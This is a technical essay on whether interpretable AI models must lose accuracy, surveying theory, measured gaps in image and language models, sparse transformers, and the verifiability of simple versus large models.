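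Better methods don't seem to reduce the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked language models 1,400 questions about facts they could not work out by reasoning. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a model's size, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months for skills such as reasoning. A small model has a large approximation error when the task requires knowing a billion facts.

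### Keeping the facts in a database

The usual reply is to store the facts outside the model. A rule such as "find the person's row and return the date" stays the same length whether the database has ten rows or a billion. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. A model's size limits how many facts it can hold in its parameters, but a small, fixed circuit can recall any number of facts by looking them up.

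Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) put the idea into practice in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. During training, they gave the model no credit for predicting facts it could retrieve from a database, so it learned to look them up. The resulting models were competitive with much larger ones on standard tests. *KARLA* (2026) covers the case where a user already has a database, and generates the training examples from it.

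Storing facts in a table instead of a model's parameters doesn't reduce the total amount of information. Reading a billion facts at one per second would take 32 years, so nobody could read the whole table. But a person can trace an answer to a single row and correct that row without changing anything else, which isn't possible when the facts are spread over billions of parameters. For many purposes, this is most of what people want from a readable model.

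The part that remains is smaller but still not simple, because Zhao and colleagues' system needs a neural network to interpret the question and phrase the answer. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that large models scored about twice as high as small ones on facts stored in their parameters, while language skill depended much less on size. That suggests a moderate-sized network could be enough, though it would still have far more parameters than a person can read. A database also works only for knowledge that people can write down as records, and it is hard to see how records could capture what a face looks like from the side.

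### Predictors that can learn anything

A general AI system would have to predict many kinds of pattern, including ones its developers never thought of. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that this kind of generality requires complexity. His theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

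The argument has three premises.

1. Every predictor has a contrary sequence, which it gets wrong at every step. To generate it, run the predictor and always write the opposite digit.
2. The program that does this is the predictor plus a few fixed lines, so the contrary sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
3. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, its contrary sequence must have a complexity above n.

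Conclusion: a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least about n.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses the previous digit of the sequence. Its contrary sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is very simple. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because the contrary program can always output the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

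The limit is nearly exact, because Legg also constructed a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and whose own complexity is only slightly greater than n. For n = 1,000, the difference is about 21 bits plus a constant.

A second theorem applies to any formal system of axioms and rules that never proves a falsehood. Beyond some value of n, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg estimates that the barrier appears when n is around 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of text.

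Legg extends both results to agents that learn from rewards, since choosing good actions requires predicting which ones will be rewarded. This seems to undermine both the second premise of the case for restriction and the third, that simple models can be verified. If a capable agent has to be a general predictor, it can't be simple, and nobody can prove how general it is.

But a policy for one task need not be a general predictor. Legg also proved that every sequence has a predictor about as simple as the sequence itself, and that very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually always be right on any sequence that becomes all 0s after some point, however complicated its beginning. A lender's rule has to work only on loan applications, not on sequences built to defeat it.

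The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely hard to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence generated by a program that needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce the nth digit. It tries every short program and predicts using one that matches the digits so far. This predictor is simple only in that its description is short. After 100 digits, it could need about 10⁶¹ steps to make the next guess, which is more than any computer could run.

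Large neural networks don't meet Legg's condition in practice either. A program of probably a few thousand bits can use a standard cipher with a secret key to generate a long stream of digits that no existing system can predict unless someone breaks the cipher. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a large network to beat a small model on tasks that people care about. The result on proof rules out proving that a predictor is fully general, but someone can still prove that a particular policy never exceeds a speed limit.

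### Which tasks each reason affects

The approximation problem mainly affects tasks in which many raw inputs matter together, such as recognising images, speech or movements from sensor readings. It matters much less for scoring loans or predicting reoffending, where a few variables hold most of the predictive information. The storage problem affects answering open-ended questions and predicting text, because the next word is often a name or a date. A policy that steers a vehicle or scores a loan application needs few independent facts. Legg's theorems apply only to systems that are meant to learn any pattern they meet, and to attempts to prove that a system can do so. A chatbot that accepts photographs has both the approximation and storage problems, and a database can reduce only the storage problem.

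## Measured gaps in image recognition and language modelling

There are theoretical reasons to expect simple models to do worse on photographs and text, but they don't predict how much worse. Most measurements come from partly readable designs. A large neural network, the *backbone*, turns the image or text into a list of numbers, and a person can read only the short calculation from those numbers to the answer. Few researchers still test fully readable designs.

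### Readable from pixel to answer

A fully readable model can be far less accurate than a neural network even at recognising handwritten digits, a much easier task than recognising animals or street scenes. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) tested a linear classifier that gives every pixel a weight for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest total. Its 7,850 parameters can be printed as ten small pictures. It misread 12.0% of the test digits, about 13 times as many as the 0.95% misread by LeNet-5, a neural network from the same paper. Straightening slanted digits beforehand cut the linear classifier's error to 8.4%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy.

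### Patches and prototypes

Later designs keep the neural network but limit how it can reach an answer. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced the BagNet, which divides an image into small overlapping squares. A network scores each square for every category using only that square's contents. The BagNet then adds up each category's scores, regardless of where the squares are, and picks the category with the highest total. A viewer can see how much each square contributed, for example that a square with a beak in it added four points to "hawk" and a square of sky added none.

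Brendel and Bethge tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With squares 33 pixels wide, the BagNet's top five guesses included the right category for 87.6% of the images. The figure for ResNet-50, the ordinary network they had modified, is about 93%, so the restriction raised the error rate from about 7% to 12.4%. A person can trace a BagNet's answer to particular squares, but the network that scores the squares is still opaque.

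The accuracy lost by averaging over patches varies a lot among newer backbones. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) tested this on CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier using the whole-image summary from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, was right 89.5% of the time, while one using the average of DINOv2's patch outputs was right 68.6% of the time. The two methods scored about the same with another backbone, which was trained on labelled pictures. Patch outputs are not strictly local in either network, because the patches exchange information inside it.

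A *prototype network* compares parts of an image with stored examples. During training it learns prototypes, each a list of numbers that stands for a small part of a training picture, such as the wing of one blackbird. For a new photograph, the backbone turns each region into a list of the same kind. The model measures how closely any region matches each prototype and uses a weighted sum of these similarities to choose its answer. The explanation takes the form "this wing looks like that wing", although a person may not see why the backbone treats the two wings as alike.

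*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the prototype design. Adding a prototype layer to several ordinary networks lowered their accuracy on CUB by at most 3.5 percentage points. A recent prototype network, in *Diverse by Design* (2026), reaches 81.7% on CUB, 7.8 points below the DINOv2 classifier. The two may have different backbones, so this gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by using prototypes.

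InfoDisent, a related method, replaces the last step of an already trained network with one designed for explanation. *AtomEx* (2026) reports that, in a matched comparison on ImageNet, this lowers the accuracy of a standard vision network from 81.1% to 79.2%, or 19 more mistakes per 1,000 images. It also reports finding no public ImageNet versions of four leading prototype networks. For two of the four, the published versions recognise only birds and cars. Evidence about prototype networks therefore comes mainly from narrow image collections in which a few body parts or car parts distinguish the classes.

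### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores an image for each concept on a list, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the category from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. In principle, a user can look at the scores, notice that the score for the beak is wrong, and correct it.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared concept bottleneck models with a direct classifier, which skips the concepts and takes a weighted sum of the backbone's outputs. The concept scores came from models trained to match pictures with text, including SAIL and SigLIP.

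| Test | Backbone | Source of concept scores | Direct classifier | Concept bottleneck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 points |
| 100 ImageNet categories | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 90.1% | 1.2 |
| 100 ImageNet categories | Perception Encoder | SigLIP | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| 365 kinds of place | ResNet-50 | SAIL | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |

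ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and Perception Encoder from 2025. With the best current components, the concept bottleneck loses less than half a point on the easier test. On the places test, the best concept bottleneck has improved from 43.7% in a 2023 paper to 54.6%. Tapli and colleagues don't report a direct classifier with the same newer backbone, so the current gap is unknown.

Part of each gap arises because training fails to find the best model of the required form. When Tapli and colleagues trained the bottleneck to imitate the direct classifier as well as predict the correct labels, its accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. The model's form did not change, so about a third of the original nine-point gap came from poor training.

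### How much accuracy comes through the concepts

A small gap is encouraging for readability only if the model uses the concepts. Tapli and colleagues found that many recent designs don't. In these designs, each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's outputs, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores. The two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the model can work without relying on what the concepts mean. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs", these models were still right more than 85% of the time on the 100 categories.

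The proposed remedy is to add a non-linear step between the backbone and the concept scores. With this step, replacing the concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. The choice of concepts now matters, but 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so a long list of meaningless scores can evidently carry a lot of information about an image.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, studied the same problem in pictures of birds. The usual training labels for CUB give every picture of a species the same concepts, even if the bird's legs are hidden or its tail is out of frame. These labels match what annotators saw in the individual pictures only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore get perfect concept scores by recognising the species and looking up its typical features,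 although the design is meant to infer the species from the concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts alone can identify a species by training classifiers on the annotators' labels for each picture, without the picture itself. The best one, a small neural network, named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. They then measured how well a separate classifier could recover the species from a model's concept scores, first for a model with an ordinary backbone and then for one with a BagNet, which must compute each score from a small patch of the picture.

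| Basis for the answer | Accuracy on 200 bird species |
|---|---|
| Annotators' concept labels, no image | 37.5% |
| Concept scores from small patches | 43% |
| Concept scores from the whole image | 72% |
| Prototype network in *Diverse by Design* | 81.7% |
| DINOv2, unrestricted | 89.5% |

The rows differ in backbone and training method as well as readability. The labels are also noisy because only one person annotated each picture, so honest concept models could score above 37.5%. But the drop from 72% to 43% comes from a controlled change, and suggests that much of the usual design's accuracy comes from cues elsewhere in the picture.

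Saralajew and colleagues found that even the patch version often relied on the bird's head for concepts about the wings, body or tail. In a more flexible kind of concept model, hiding the relevant body part hardly changed the concept's score. A user who looks at the wing and corrects such a score is therefore changing a number that doesn't describe the wing.

Shorter lists of concepts make such problems easier to spot, because a person can check the names of a few dozen concepts but not thousands. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an opaque classifier and a large pool of concepts, which are patterns that a program has found in the outputs of the classifier's backbone. Each round finds the images on which the concepts chosen so far explain the classifier worst, and adds the concept that explains most of what is missing. On six image collections and two text collections,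 the resulting model matched or came close to the opaque classifier with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods.

Both models in that comparison share the backbone, so it measures only the accuracy lost by making the last step readable, which is now often close to zero. A regulator who wants to know how the system detects each concept would have to restrict the backbone too, and on the bird dataset that restriction lowers accuracy by tens of points.

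### Tables of word counts

The oldest readable language models, called *n-gram models*, count how often each word follows a given phrase in the training text. If "thank you very" occurs 100 times and "much" follows it 90 times, the model gives "much" a probability of about 90%. If a phrase isn't in the training text, the model uses the counts for shorter phrases. Anyone can trace a prediction to these counts.

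*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) tested a model that counts phrases of up to five words. Its perplexity was 67.6, which means its average uncertainty about each word was equivalent to choosing among about 68 equally likely words. On the same test, a single neural network reached 30.0 in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016). The gap in log-perplexity is 0.81. By comparison, OpenAI reported an improvement of 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to a recent model, though on different text and measured per token instead of per word. The gap between the counting model and today's networks is therefore very likely larger than 0.81.

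Longer phrases would give the counting model more context, but the table grows too fast. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, there are 4.2 million possible pairs, 8.6 billion triples and 3.6 × 10¹⁶ sequences of five. Most of these sequences never occur in the training text, so the model usually has no count for the exact phrase. The five-word model already stored about 1.1 billion phrases, too many for a person to read, though a person could look up any one of them.

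Rules that combine such counts can describe much of what a neural network does. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, wrote families of rules, including some that ignore some of the earlier words. For 79% of predictions on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia, at least one rule had the same top choice as the network. But Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing the network's answer. A working rule-based model would also need a readable way to choose the rule in advance, and these figures don't show that such a method exists.

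### Forcing most weights to zero

A newer approach keeps the *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, but removes nearly all of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. In an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron affects thousands of others and usually does many unrelated jobs. If a neuron has only a few connections, a person might be able to follow them.

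The method adds one operation to normal training. After each update, the program keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing the largest by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. The fraction starts at 100% and falls gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Gao and colleagues then looked for *circuits*, the parts of the network that perform particular jobs. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program attaches an on-off switch to every *node*, which is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. A node that is off always outputs its average value. The program adjusts the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while keeping the model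 accurate. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Switching off only the circuits' nodes badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network couldn't do the tasks well without them.

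Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets to close, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes this average, so they predicted that the model would close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because nobody had yet observed the behaviour.

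Making a model of fixed total size sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Plotting circuit size against loss shows this trade-off as a curve. Widening the model by adding neurons, while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, improves both circuit size and loss and so shifts the whole curve. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can, and training has more places to put each non-zero weight.

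The gap in computing is much larger. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered non-zero weights don't fit into the solid blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. On the H100, a common AI chip, the units that multiply solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to be at a disadvantage even on chips built for them, because connecting arbitrary pairs of points takes extra space on the chip.

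They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists scalability and unstable training as the method's main limitations.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is useful for checking a model only if it shows what the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with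 about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". The search can therefore produce a circuit for a task the model never learned.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times on examples with one man and one woman, and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. Many of them just chose the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. These circuits failed on sentences about two women or two men, which the full model got right 81% of the time.

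Drori blames the pruning program, not sparse training. He also set nodes that were off to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Still, a regulator who relied on the pruned circuit would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. The 16-fold figure depends on the same kind of search.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the words whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, matters near words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passes if it applies to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and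 restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes weights several times more likely to have a short description that passes the test. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no such description. Some of these have too little effect to measure, and others may need a longer description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models have a short description that passes.

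### Cheaper ways to make networks sparse

Other kinds of sparsity may reduce performance less. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the weights. Each layer of the paper's small model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight that respond most strongly to each token stay active. Because so few can be active, each neuron tends to specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

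In the readability test, a language model described a neuron from examples and then used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50%. To match the dense model's loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model's 1,024 per layer. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting active neurons from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width.

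These penalties are much smaller than a hundredfold, but they apply to a looser kind of readability. The connections between neurons are still dense, and so is the *attention* mechanism, which moves information from one word to another. The model was also trained only on very short children's stories, and nobody knows whether eight active neurons per layer would be enough for a model that writes legal advice.

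Developers can also make attention sparse after ordinary training. Barez and colleagues describe the performance of the resulting models as close to the original. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the most important parts of the attention mechanism before and after this change overlapped by only about 40–50%, so the sparse model had partly reorganised how it does the task. This is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original model, but not for a regulator who would allow only the sparse one.

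### Converting computing into years

A penalty in computing is easier to judge as a delay. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a sixth. If a readable model needs P times as much computing as a dense one, the delay in years is

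ln P / ln 6.

For P = 100, a developer of readable models with the same budget would match the performance of today's dense models in about 2.6 years. This estimate depends on the rate of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay for a 100-fold penalty | Delay for a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

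The conversion assumes that better algorithms help sparse and dense models equally. If many improvements work only for dense models, the delay grows each year. The conversion also assumes a fixed computing budget. If developers quadrupled their computing every year, the combined gain would be 24-fold a year, and the delay for a 100-fold penalty would fall to about 1.4 years. With either budget, dense models would keep improving too, so sparse models would stay behind by the same interval.

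Measuring the gap as a delay in reaching a given ability also leaves out the cost of using the model. If a dense model produces an answer for one cent, an equally able sparse model would cost between one and ten dollars per answer at the estimated penalty.

The most doubtful assumption is that the penalty stays the same for large models. Gao and colleagues measured it on models with at most tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they name matching GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as a goal for future sparse models. Today's readable models are therefore more than six years behind the dense ones. A lag of 2.6 years might be possible if someone spent a leading laboratory's budget on sparse training and the method kept working.

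### Intrinsic limits or too little searching

These gaps could exist mainly because no readable model is good enough, or mainly because few people have looked for one.

Rudin suggests that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on non-noisy problems such as vision, which fits the view that the limits are intrinsic. The bird results fit it too, because accuracy fell sharply when each concept score had to come from a small patch. Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that capable language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

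Researchers have put far more effort into dense networks, in which everything connects to everything, than into readable ones. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that the field moved towards dense networks partly because of parallel chips, and that decision trees would be more common without such chips. But they also expect trees to do worse than neural networks on images and language.

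Recent progress also suggests that some of the gap comes from the difficulty of finding good readable models. Better training closed a third of the gap for one concept bottleneck model, and widening sparse transformers improved both loss and readability. Dense networks may also be more readable than most researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a dense model's neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as the features researchers extract with special programs. If so, part of the remaining work is to find a good way to read existing models.

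The evidence suggests that when only the last step has to be readable, the remaining performance gap is small and probably arises mostly because good models of this kind are hard to find. The hundredfold penalty for sparse transformers also seems to come more from the difficulty of finding good models than from a limit on what sparse models can do, since sparse models with the same loss as dense ones do exist, at least at small sizes.

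If the whole model has to be short enough for one person to read, approximation very likely accounts for the larger part of the performance loss. A sparse transformer with ten million non-zero weights is too long, because reading it at one weight a minute, eight hours a day, would take 57 years. Much smaller models would have to omit most of the facts and exceptions that language requires.

Measuring how the computing penalty changes with model size would be most informative. If the penalty is still about a hundredfold at a billion non-zero weights, building large sparse models is mainly a matter of money and engineering. If it keeps rising, sparse models will fall further behind dense ones regardless of spending.

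## Why a simple model is not always verifiable, or a verifiable one simple

Reading a model and proving something about it are different tasks. The third premise of the argument for restriction, that simple models can be verified, holds for small trees, scorecards and the simplest additive models, but not for short programs in general. Some models that nobody could read are easy to verify.

### Why small trees are easy to check

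Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions, and a regulator wants proof that it never approves anyone with more than three missed payments. For each leaf that approves, the regulator checks whether the answers leading to it allow more than three missed payments. The tree has at most eight leaves, so the proof takes at most eight steps, however many possible applicants there are. Checking a property that compares two applicants, such as "an extra missed payment never helps", takes at most 64 steps, one for each pair of leaves.

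Neural networks are harder to check because of how their parts combine. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and passes the total along. Otherwise it is "off" and passes along zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a single weighted sum, which is as easy to check as a scorecard. But 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years. The real number can be much lower, as with 100 units in a single layer with only two inputs, which produce at most 5,051 patterns. Solvers can also rule out many patterns at once, much as GOSDT does with trees.

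However, no known shortcut works for every network. Finding an input that breaks a property is NP-hard, like finding the best decision tree. It is also *NP-complete*, because a proposed answer is quick to check. It is NP-hard because on-off units can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x means "not x", and a unit that receives x + y − 1 outputs 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output 1.

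Adding up small trees creates the same problem. A tree with four leaves can output 1 if the condition "x or y or not z" holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of 400 such trees can reach 400 only if some input meets all 400 conditions, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem. The sum may therefore be hard to check even though each tree is easy to read and check.

### Measuring the largest disagreement with a trusted model

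Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, used these differences between model classes to make safety audits more precise. They compute the *maximum deviation*, the largest disagreement between a new model f and a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all inputs x in C.

Here D measures the disagreement, for example as a difference in predicted probability. C is the *certification set*, which should contain every input the model could receive, including very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference model might be a credit score that lenders have used for decades or a decision tree that engineers have approved.

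If both models are trees, each gives a constant answer within a leaf, so the software only has to compare the leaves that overlap. For an additive model, the highest possible score is the sum of the highest points of its curves, so the software can search one curve at a time. With 20 curves of 30 steps each, it checks 600 values instead of 3.5 × 10²⁹ combinations. The result is exact for both trees and additive models.

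This shortcut fails for additive models that also use pairs of inputs, although these models were much more accurate on the bicycle data. The age that maximises the map for one pair may give a low value on another map that also uses age, and finding the best overall combination of values is NP-hard in general. A model with only a few such maps is probably still manageable. For random forests and boosted trees, Wei and colleagues compute upper and lower limits on the deviation, which a longer search can tighten. They have no method designed for neural networks.

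| Model | Can a person read it in full? | Work needed to find its highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 8 leaves | Yes | 8 leaves |
| Tree with 100,000 leaves | No | 100,000 leaves |
| Additive model, 20 curves of 30 steps | Yes | 600 values |
| Additive model with many pairs of inputs | Partly | NP-hard in general |
| Sum of 100 trees with 8 leaves each | No | NP-hard in general, up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations |
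| Network with 100 on-off units | No | NP-hard in general, up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns |

On census income data, the method revealed a probable flaw in an explainable boosting machine. The model gave an oddly low score to people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. In a simplified mortgage example, another explainable boosting machine rated some applicants with a debt-to-income ratio above 52% much more favourably than the reference tree did, because they had requested preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's predictions for these applicants. But the tree also gave everyone in one large group the same 65% chance of approval, while the boosting machine gave lower chances to members with more debt and less income, which seems more sensible.

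A large deviation is therefore worth investigating but isn't necessarily a fault. The new model may also be unsafe even if the deviation is small, because both models may make the same mistake.

Less readable models don't always deviate more. On the income data, the upper limit on a random forest's deviation from a single tree fell as the number of trees grew, possibly because averaging smooths the predictions.

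### Short programs that are hard to analyse

Trees and additive models finish after a small, fixed number of steps. A program with a loop may run forever, and even a very short one can be extremely hard to analyse.

A *Turing machine* is a minimal computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. With five states and two symbols, its whole program is a table of ten entries, each giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The fifth *busy beaver* value is the largest number of steps any such machine takes on a blank tape before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could prove this was the maximum until 2024, when an online collaboration completed a proof that a computer can check.

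The proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. General methods worked for all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever stops depends on an unsolved problem in arithmetic. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number n is followed by 3n/2 and each odd n by (3n − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probability estimate puts the chance of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, but does not prove that the machine runs forever. According to BusyBeaverWiki's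 *BB(6)*, finding the six-state value requires solving a problem of this kind. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once.

Specifying a six-state machine takes about 56 bits, fewer than the 63 needed to identify one of the depth-four trees in the first section. A regulator who defined "simple" as "having a short program" would therefore permit systems that nobody can verify. These machines are extreme cases found by exhaustive search, and programmers usually write programs that are easier to analyse. Still, limiting loops and memory helps verification more than limiting length. Even a small tree runs in a loop when it steers a vehicle, because each action changes the next input, so checking each leaf separately is not enough.

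### Large models that are easy to check

A dosing table with a billion rows is too long for a person to read, but a program can confirm in a single pass that no row exceeds the maximum dose. Checking a tree with 100,000 leaves against an eight-leaf reference takes at most 800,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

Some neural networks are also easy to check for particular properties. If all the weights in a network of on-off units are zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output. Checking the sign of every weight is enough to prove this, and it is quick even for a billion weights. Developers can also train networks so that proofs about them succeed, but this reduces accuracy, as a later section discusses.

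Mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for anyone to read. The busy beaver proof has about 38,000 lines. Blanchard and colleagues note that someone who trusts Coq, the program that checks it, needs to read only a 121-line file with the definitions and the main statement. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a 17.4-million-line proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic's models. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months.

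### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most large networks don't have a structure that makes proofs easy, but understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this approach, called *compact proofs*. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and computes a level of performance that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true.

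*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and measure its exact accuracy.

They then worked out the mechanism. The network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used the structure of these networks to prove that a network that is correct on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be correct on sequences that mix them. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst case for them.

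| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of worst cases | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. Grouping the small numbers shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

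The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst case for different parts of the network separately. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's score by 5 only when the largest number is 10, and another lowers it by 5 only when the largest number is 60. The score never drops by more than 5, but a proof that doesn't track the largest number has to allow for a drop of 10.

Unexplained errors make this much worse in larger networks. If 100 parts each have an independent error of 1%, the total error is typically about 10%, because the errors partly cancel. A proof has to allow for 100% if it can't rule out that all the errors add up in the same direction. Even in these tiny networks, one simplification had a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than its actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

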